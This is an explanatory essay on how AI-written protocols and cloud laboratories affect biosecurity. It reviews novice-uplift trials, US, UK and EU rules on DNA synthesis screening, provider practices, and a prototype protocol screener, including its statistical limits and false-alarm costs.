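AI could complicate this further. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, repeats an earlier observation that a person can design an experiment on a laptop in one jurisdiction and have robots carry it out in another. A hosted model can add a third jurisdiction. If a student in France asked a model running in the United States to write a protocol for a laboratory in Singapore, and the protocol contained controlled information, officials would have to decide whether the student or the model's provider had exported it, and from which country. Export controls also deal mainly with transfers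 across borders, so they offer much less protection when the customer and the laboratory are in the same country.

Brockmann and colleagues also concluded that a cloud laboratory would probably help a weapons programme only with development and testing. Military-scale production would be very hard to hide, and the programme would still face other obstacles, including access to materials, cost and practical knowledge. A state could use a cloud laboratory to add research capacity it lacked, while a small group might need fewer trained people.

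This judgement about scenarios is based mainly on published work. It gives good reason to doubt that a cloud laboratory could supply a whole weapons programme, but it's less reassuring about the early stages, where trained staff and good equipment matter a great deal. Some of the evidence is also getting old. The paper's claim that users still need laboratory experience rests partly on *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, a 2024 review by Arias and Taylor, two engineers at Carnegie Mellon, which predates AutoDNA and Ginkgo's AI agent.

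### Whether robots replace hands-on skill

Successful laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. For example, students learn by trial and error how fast they can release a pipette's plunger without drawing up a bubble. Discussions of biological misuse often treat the lack of this knowledge as a barrier.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* argues that capable models combined with remote laboratories make it easier for non-experts to run sophisticated experiments. Writing for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard. Their article is informed opinion, drawing on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience, and does not measure what novices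 can do with a robot.

Turner describes the change at AutoDNA a little differently, saying that automated laboratories can reduce the practical expertise their users need, but that human expertise still supports the system even when the person requesting an experiment has none. Turner also notes that the AutoDNA study doesn't establish that novices could do dangerous work, or measure how much help they would get.

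These views can be reconciled. Someone who has never held a pipette can get 17 blue wells from a robot, so for that person the robot has replaced pipetting skill. But if the wells come out pale, someone still has to work out why, as staff did for the uneven wells in the GPT-5 project. A customer in the same position would have relied on the staff's knowledge without needing to have it themselves.

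I would be wrong to treat this as a mere relocation of labour, because it also changes who can stop an experiment.

A novice working alone may fail without involving anyone else, but one who needs help from a laboratory's staff gives them a chance to see the work and ask what it's for. This protection depends on the staff's attention and the company's willingness to turn down a paying client. It would weaken if software could diagnose pale wells by itself, since the staff would have less reason to look.

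Contract research organisations, whose staff carry out experiments for clients, mostly by hand, existed long before robotic laboratories. The researcher who answered Reid considers these firms a greater concern than cloud laboratories for specialised work. Automation is useful for running the same protocol many times, but automating a one-off experiment is often more trouble than it's worth. However, a scientist at a contract firm handles the samples and may notice something odd, which a liquid-handling robot won't. There doesn't seem to be any published comparison of how often each kind of company spots a worrying request.

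### A trial with 153 novices

The best experimental evidence on AI and hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

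Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included no benefit.

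*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much clearer effect on work done entirely at a computer. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an improvement far too large to be due to chance.

The novices' lack of hands-on skill doesn't fully explain the contrast, because the models had often given them incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' conversations with the models. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

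Neither result applies directly to cloud laboratories. In the trial, people worked by hand in a fully equipped laboratory with materials on site. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work, which is the arrangement at a cloud laboratory.

Robots could help novices a great deal if clumsy handling caused most of the failures. But if the cause was bad advice, a robot would carry out that advice, and better models would help more than better machines. The reanalysis suggests that advice was at least part of the problem. Writing a protocol for a cloud laboratory also seems more like the computer tasks than like bench work, which is a reason to take the larger improvement seriously. But one wrong answer can make a multi-step protocol fail, and someone still has to recognise the failure.

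In a more direct test, novices would order a harmless experiment, such as the 17 blue wells, from a real cloud laboratory. Only half of them could use AI, and the researchers would record how often the laboratory's staff had to step in. Without that record, a success could reflect the staff's skill more than the model's.

### What AI-written protocols change

AI-written protocols could make cloud laboratories easier to use, increase requests, and reduce contact between customers and staff. The evidence for these changes is uneven.

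| Possible change | What people have observed | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Less coding skill needed | Ginkgo accepts protocols in ordinary language | Many new people will be able to use cloud laboratories |
| More requests | Some laboratories already use AI agents in routine work | Requests will grow faster than the staff who review them |
| Fewer conversations | Ginkgo's agent replies with a price and a feasibility assessment | Staff will know less about what customers want to do |

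The need for coding skill was already falling before language models arrived. Lab Manager describes Emerald's customers designing experiments through a point-and-click program. AI goes further by accepting requests in prose and helping to connect the machines. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) announces a shared specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory instruments. The company says the standard cuts the work of integrating equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. This claim comes from the developer and concerns an early version, and connecting a robot doesn't guarantee that an experiment will work.

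Easier integration would also make surveys of cloud laboratories less informative. A liquid-handling robot can cost about $16,000, and free software can control it, so a small laboratory can automate its own bench work without appearing in any count. The user still has to understand the biology and fix the hardware.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the volume and speed of biological work and the number of people attempting it. The forecast that cloud laboratories will receive more requests is plausible but mostly untested. The agenda treats accidents, particularly those among well-meaning hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, as at least as great a concern as deliberate misuse.

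Adoption of AI agents in laboratories still seems low. SelectScience's *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* (2026) reports that 5% of laboratories were using them in full production in January 2026. The survey came from Cenevo, which sells laboratory software, and had 113 respondents, so 5% is about six people. It also covered life-science laboratories in general, so the 5% may include agents that summarise data but don't send requests to a cloud laboratory.

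If requests do increase, staff time could limit how many a company can handle. Suppose its scientists spend half an hour discussing each new experiment with the customer. Twenty requests a week would take ten hours, and 200 would take 100, more than two full-time jobs. The company could hire more scientists, make customers wait, or let software handle most of the requests.

Those discussions are easy to undervalue because their main purpose is commercial. Staff ask about a protocol to find out whether it suits their instruments, but they also learn something about the customer's aims. Someone who sends a vague request for blue wells will probably get a call asking how blue the wells should be and what they are for. If an AI system fills in the volumes and produces a complete protocol, the laboratory has less reason to call. Nobody seems to have measured how often such calls reveal a safety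 or security problem, so it's hard to estimate what a laboratory would lose without them.

A software agent could also improve on current practice by asking every customer, at any hour, the purpose of an experiment and saving the answers with the protocol. An experienced scientist may be better at noticing an answer that doesn't fit the experiment. Providers could make it easier to compare the two by publishing how many requests they receive, how many staff discuss with the customer, and how many they decline.

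## Screening rules for customers, DNA orders and experiments

Before a request reaches a robot, someone can check the customer, any DNA the customer has ordered, and the experiment itself. Governments have written detailed rules for DNA orders and the people who place them, but the company and the customer's institution mostly decide whether anyone screens a whole experiment at a cloud laboratory. Of the three checks, AI-written protocols affect experiment screening most.

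### Three checks on one harmless order

| | Customer screening | Sequence screening | Protocol screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Identity, and whether the stated use is legitimate | The ordered DNA or RNA | The materials, steps, setting and purpose of the whole experiment |
| Who can do it | The DNA company or the cloud laboratory | The DNA company, sometimes with another firm's software | The cloud laboratory, or a safety committee at the customer's institution |
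| When | At sign-up, and again if an order raises questions | After the order and before synthesis | Before the run, and again if the protocol changes |

Sequences of concern are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If screening software finds a match in an order, an expert examines it and the company contacts the customer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains how the US government's 2023 guidance combines this with customer screening. Companies should verify every customer's identity, but they need to establish a legitimate use only when the order contains a sequence of concern or something else looks odd, such as a proposed use that doesn't fit the customer's job.

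Suppose a student orders the jellyfish gene for a protein that glows green. The DNA company confirms the student's identity, finds no sequence of concern, and ships the DNA to a cloud laboratory. In one experiment, a robot mixes the DNA with cell extract in a sealed plate, measures the glow and throws the plate away. In another, a robot puts the gene into living soil bacteria, and the laboratory ships them to the student, who wants to sprinkle them on a vegetable bed. Neither experiment is likely to hurt anyone, but the second would release a genetically modified organism, so someone should ask whether the student has permission. The DNA company's checks can't answer that question, because both experiments use the same DNA.

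Each company also has only part of the information. The DNA company doesn't see the protocol, and the cloud laboratory may know the DNA only as a tube labelled "green protein". If the student changes the experiment after the tube arrives, the DNA company has no reason to review the order again. The blue-dye experiment uses no DNA, so it would never go through sequence screening.

### How the American rules changed

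DNA companies began screening orders voluntarily. After the attacks of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech tested software that compared orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. The government's first guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary and covered only companies selling double-stranded DNA. The 2023 version was still voluntary, but it added RNA and single-stranded DNA and extended the guidance to research institutions, users, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

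In April 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from providers that followed the framework. Providers had to state that they followed it, screen orders, check customers who wanted sequences of concern, report suspicious requests and keep records.

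The framework named cloud laboratories, using the broad definition given earlier, but their duties depended on what they sold. According to *For Customers*, a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a cloud laboratory that made and distributed DNA as a "transactional service" was a provider and had to screen its orders. The center's page for providers classed other cloud laboratories as customers, which had to buy DNA from a compliant provider. The framework did not require either group to review the experiments.

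The funding requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that such research makes up 25% of US research on human pathogens. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for stricter screening and a way for DNA companies to share data, but it did not bind any company.

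The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a much stricter system. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. After a violation, a researcher's institution can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

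The policy also requires new benchtop synthesizers to refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This matters for automated laboratories because a system like AutoDNA can design and make DNA in the same building, without an outside supplier. AutoDNA is in Shanghai, so the US policy doesn't cover it, but a similar laboratory with US federal funding would need compliant equipment.

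NTI's account doesn't describe any separate duties for cloud laboratories. A university cloud laboratory that spends a federal grant on DNA would have to follow the purchasing rule. A private laboratory that works only for private clients probably wouldn't, although its DNA supplier might screen every customer.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a *Science* report on how experts received the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to create a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies to new synthesizers, and only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those already in use. The government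 is phasing the rules in over 340 days, so they won't apply in full until October 2027.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A future president could change the November policy, and it doesn't cover suppliers who sell only to private customers. Congress could close both gaps with a law. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials have also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

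The United Kingdom published guidance in October 2024 that asks providers to verify a customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their details every 18 months. It covers everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but it's voluntary. The European Union may adopt stricter rules than either country. Its proposed Biotech Act, introduced in December 2025, would require companies to screen orders and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027.

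| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Cloud laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Replaced | Condition of federal funding | Funded buyers and their suppliers | Named, as providers or customers |
| US executive order, May 2025 | Led to the November 2026 policy | Federal agencies only | Agencies that write and apply the rules | Only through the rules it led to |
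| US policy, November 2026 | Phasing in until October 2027 | Condition of federal funding | Funded buyers and certified suppliers | No separate duty reported |
| S. 3741 | Before Congress | Would bind | Suppliers, including those with only private customers | No separate duty reported |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Published | No | Users, providers, resellers and synthesizer makers | Presumably as users or providers |
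| EU Biotech Act | Proposed | Would bind | Companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, and synthesizer makers | Presumably if they make or sell DNA |

AI comes up in this debate mainly as a reason to screen DNA or as a designer of new sequences. NTI wants NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences. Published accounts of these rules don't describe any special treatment for orders or protocols written by AI. This is reasonable for DNA orders, since a gene has the same sequence whether a student or a model wrote it. Protocols are different because the reviewer also has to judge their purpose, and a model may have written the explanation of that purpose as well as the steps.

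### What providers say they do

Several DNA companies have published statements about their screening. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* briefly declares that the company complies with the 2024 framework and will update the statement if anything changes. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening* makes a similar commitment and adds that the company belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol.

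These are the companies' own statements, and they refer to a framework that the government has now replaced. A customer can learn from them what a company has promised, but not how often its screening works. The November policy should produce better evidence, because NIST will test both screening tools and suppliers.

Under the IGSC protocol, members keep the screening result for every gene order for at least eight years. They don't sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers unless the resellers identify the final users and show that those users comply with the rules.

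The share of the market that screens its orders depends on whether you count providers or orders. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Mehta and Hopkins write that most major providers were screening by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent. These claims can both be right if a few large companies fill most of the orders. Some companies may also screen without announcing it.

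Cloud laboratories have published less about how they review experiments. Emerald has said that it vets both, and Ginkgo has endorsed bills on DNA screening. Outsiders cannot learn from this what criteria the companies use to refuse an experiment, how many they have refused, or what qualifications the people who decide have.

Some of this silence has a security reason. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. One is "strategic ambiguity", which means publishing too little for a bad actor to work out which companies have weak screening. Another is for 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. A cloud laboratory could similarly publish how many experiments it reviews and refuses without revealing what triggered each refusal.

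### Who would screen the experiment

In a November 2026 commentary on AutoDNA, James Zou writes that "a key safeguard is to screen proposed experiments before they are conducted". In that passage, which Turner quotes, Zou doesn't specify who would do the screening or what standard they would use. Turner adds that evaluators should test the complete system, including whether its screening detects prohibited experiments when an agent can act as well as write text.

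Universities already do something similar under guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health, which call for biosafety committees at research institutions to oversee work with recombinant or synthetic DNA. Such a committee would be well placed to ask about the vegetable bed. But committees usually approve a whole project, which may involve hundreds of runs, and a start-up or private individual may not have a committee. A cloud laboratory could ask for proof of approval and compare it with the protocol, but it would need its own reviewer for customers without a committee.

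The US government also reviews some research directly. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, on its principles, which include ruling out some kinds of research and holding researchers, institutions and funders accountable. The policy is closer to protocol screening than any of the DNA rules because it considers the work itself. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation found the wording vague. A programmer can't turn a policy into a reliable automatic check if experts can't agree on which studies it covers.

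The RAND researchers who counted 15 cloud-laboratory organisations proposed a security consortium for the industry. Members could agree on how to check customers and experiments, so that a customer refused by one laboratory would be less likely to find another with looser checks. Because so few services are open to outsiders, a handful of companies could cover most of the market.

The history of DNA screening suggests how a consortium of cloud laboratories might develop. Seven companies formed the first DNA-synthesis consortium in 2006 and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A second group wrote a code of conduct in which human experts examined the closest match to each order. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which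 they would keep updating. Critics said it would catch less, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. The IGSC, founded that November, still exists. A cloud-laboratory consortium would probably need paid staff, and it would face the same argument over how much to leave to software.

### A prototype with eight examples

*Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a working prototype that screens protocols automatically. Gault, an independent researcher with a background in microbiology and software, built it for a hackathon in April 2026. It runs in a web browser and is meant for "early triage, not adjudication", so it sorts protocols for people to review.

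The program accepts several formats, including Emerald's and one similar to Autoprotocol. It converts each protocol into a common list of materials, operations and facility details, and notes anything missing. It then draws a graph that links each material to the steps that use it. It runs ten fixed checks for things like recombinant DNA, hazardous chemicals, human samples, regulated waste, shipping, and work the facility isn't equipped to do. A user can also send the protocol to a language model for an overall assessment. Finally, the program assigns a risk level and determines whether the protocol can pass automatically, needs clarification or must go to a person.

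The graph is the most useful idea because it lets the program check combinations of steps, which it could miss if it checked each step separately. The sealed-plate and vegetable-bed experiments would both involve recombinant DNA, but the vegetable-bed experiment would also involve living bacteria and a shipment. That combination is a good reason for a person to review it.

The program produced a report for each of Gault's eight example protocols, which included routine work, a protocol with missing information, one with human samples and one that involved shipping. This shows that software can read protocols in different formats and sort them by fixed rules, but not that it sorts them correctly. The automated tests confirm that every example produces a report with a score in the permitted range, but a program could pass them while giving every protocol the wrong score. Gault wrote both the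 examples and the rules, and the paper doesn't compare the program's decisions with those of biosafety experts.

Eight examples would be too few even if experts had supplied the correct answers. If a screener judged eight randomly chosen protocols and got all of them right, its true error rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. It would have to judge about 300 protocols without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1%. Most of those protocols should come from real customers, since invented examples tend to be tidier.

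If the language model returns a risk level, the program uses it as the final result and keeps the findings of the fixed checks in the full report. A reviewer who reads only the final result may miss a disagreement between the model and the checks. It would be safer to let the model raise the risk level but not lower it. Gault notes that the prototype also has no user authentication or permanent audit log, and that it can give false alarms or miss a problem when a protocol leaves out details about its materials.

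### What changes when AI writes the protocol

Having AI write protocols can make screening easier. A scientist's email asking for "the usual green protein test" gives screening software almost nothing to check. If a model turns the email into a protocol with named materials, quantities and destinations, a program can immediately find a shipment to a student. The laboratory can require the model to fill in fields for the organism, facility and purpose, and to ask the customer about anything missing. It can also require the original email to be submitted with the protocol so that a reviewer can compare them.

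But these advantages depend on a format the screener can read. Gault's program handles a few formats because someone wrote a converter for each, and no converter will exist for a language that a model has just invented. Even within one format, two models may describe the same experiment differently. One could write a single "transfer" command for all 17 dye wells, and another could write 17 commands under a name of its own. A screener that relied on familiar words might not treat the two descriptions the same way.

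A laboratory can avoid much of this by refusing to run anything its screener can't parse, or by sending it to a person for review. This would inconvenience researchers with unusual experiments, but it would also give them a good reason to use a public format. AI authorship probably makes screening easier with a fixed form like the one in Ginkgo's GPT-5 project, and harder with a system as free as AutoDNA. With a system that free, the laboratory should rescreen any change during a run that affects the experiment's purpose or materials.

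AI also affects customer screening. The IGSC protocol recommends checking that someone who orders a sequence of concern comes across as knowledgeable and consistent. If a model writes an honest student's answers, the company learns less about what the student understands. A phone call would help, but it would take staff time.

### False alarms, cost and confidentiality

Most experiments are harmless, so even a fairly accurate screener would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 protocols a year and ten of them need serious discussion. The screener catches nine of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore raises about 509 alarms, about 500 of them false. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes about 255 hours.

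Now suppose AI increases the number of requests to 100,000, as GovAI's forecast of more and faster biological work makes conceivable, and all the new ones are harmless. The screener raises about 5,000 false alarms, which take about 2,500 hours to review, more than one person's working year. Reviewers who find a real problem in only one in 550 alarms may also start approving flagged requests out of habit. To keep the workload the same, the laboratory would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% without missing more harmful protocols.

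DNA screeners have faced this problem for years. A short stretch of DNA is more likely than a long one to also occur in harmless organisms, so checking orders in pieces of 50 letters instead of 200 can produce more matches to investigate. The draft of the 2024 framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin-producing organism. After comments from companies and researchers, the final version covered only sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. A similar change could help protocol screening. For example, a dye protocol might include the instruction "discard the plate if bacteria grow" but use no bacteria. A screener that checks the list of materials would not need to flag it.

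Companies told the US government that screening had become a larger share of the cost of short DNA orders, because DNA kept getting cheaper to make while expert review stayed expensive. They asked for a government database of sequences of concern to reduce the work. Protocol reviewers would want something similar, but experiments are harder to catalogue than sequences because an experiment's risk depends on the combination of materials, methods and facilities. A public list of worrying experiments could also be dangerous, an objection some people raised even to a public database of sequences.

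Another weakness of lists is that they contain only what people already know about. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, predicts that list-based DNA screening will become less effective as AI designs new sequences, and recommends tools that assess what a sequence does. Protocol screening could add a second defence, because a reviewer might question an experiment's purpose even when the DNA matches nothing on a list. How often this would happen is unknown.

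Customers may object to protocol screening more than to DNA screening, because a protocol reveals more. The sequence of the green gene is public, but a company's plan for using it might be worth a patent. Blue Heron's early software protected confidentiality by comparing orders with the company's own database, so the company didn't have to send customers' sequences elsewhere. A cloud laboratory already has the protocol and could also screen it on its own computers. If it used an outside language model or a service shared with competitors, it would have to send the plan to another company, so the contract should cover who can read the plan and how long they keep it.

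Small laboratories may have to use an outside screening service. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules can favour large companies, which can afford specialist staff, and suggest that a competitive market in third-party screening would help smaller ones. They also warn that requiring screening without reliable ways to test the tools could create paperwork with little security value. NIST is now supposed to test DNA screening tools, but no comparable body tests protocol screening tools. A cloud laboratory that bought one today would have to rely on the seller's figures or assemble its own test set. That set would include harmless protocols and examples chosen by biosafety experts, who would keep the answers confidential.
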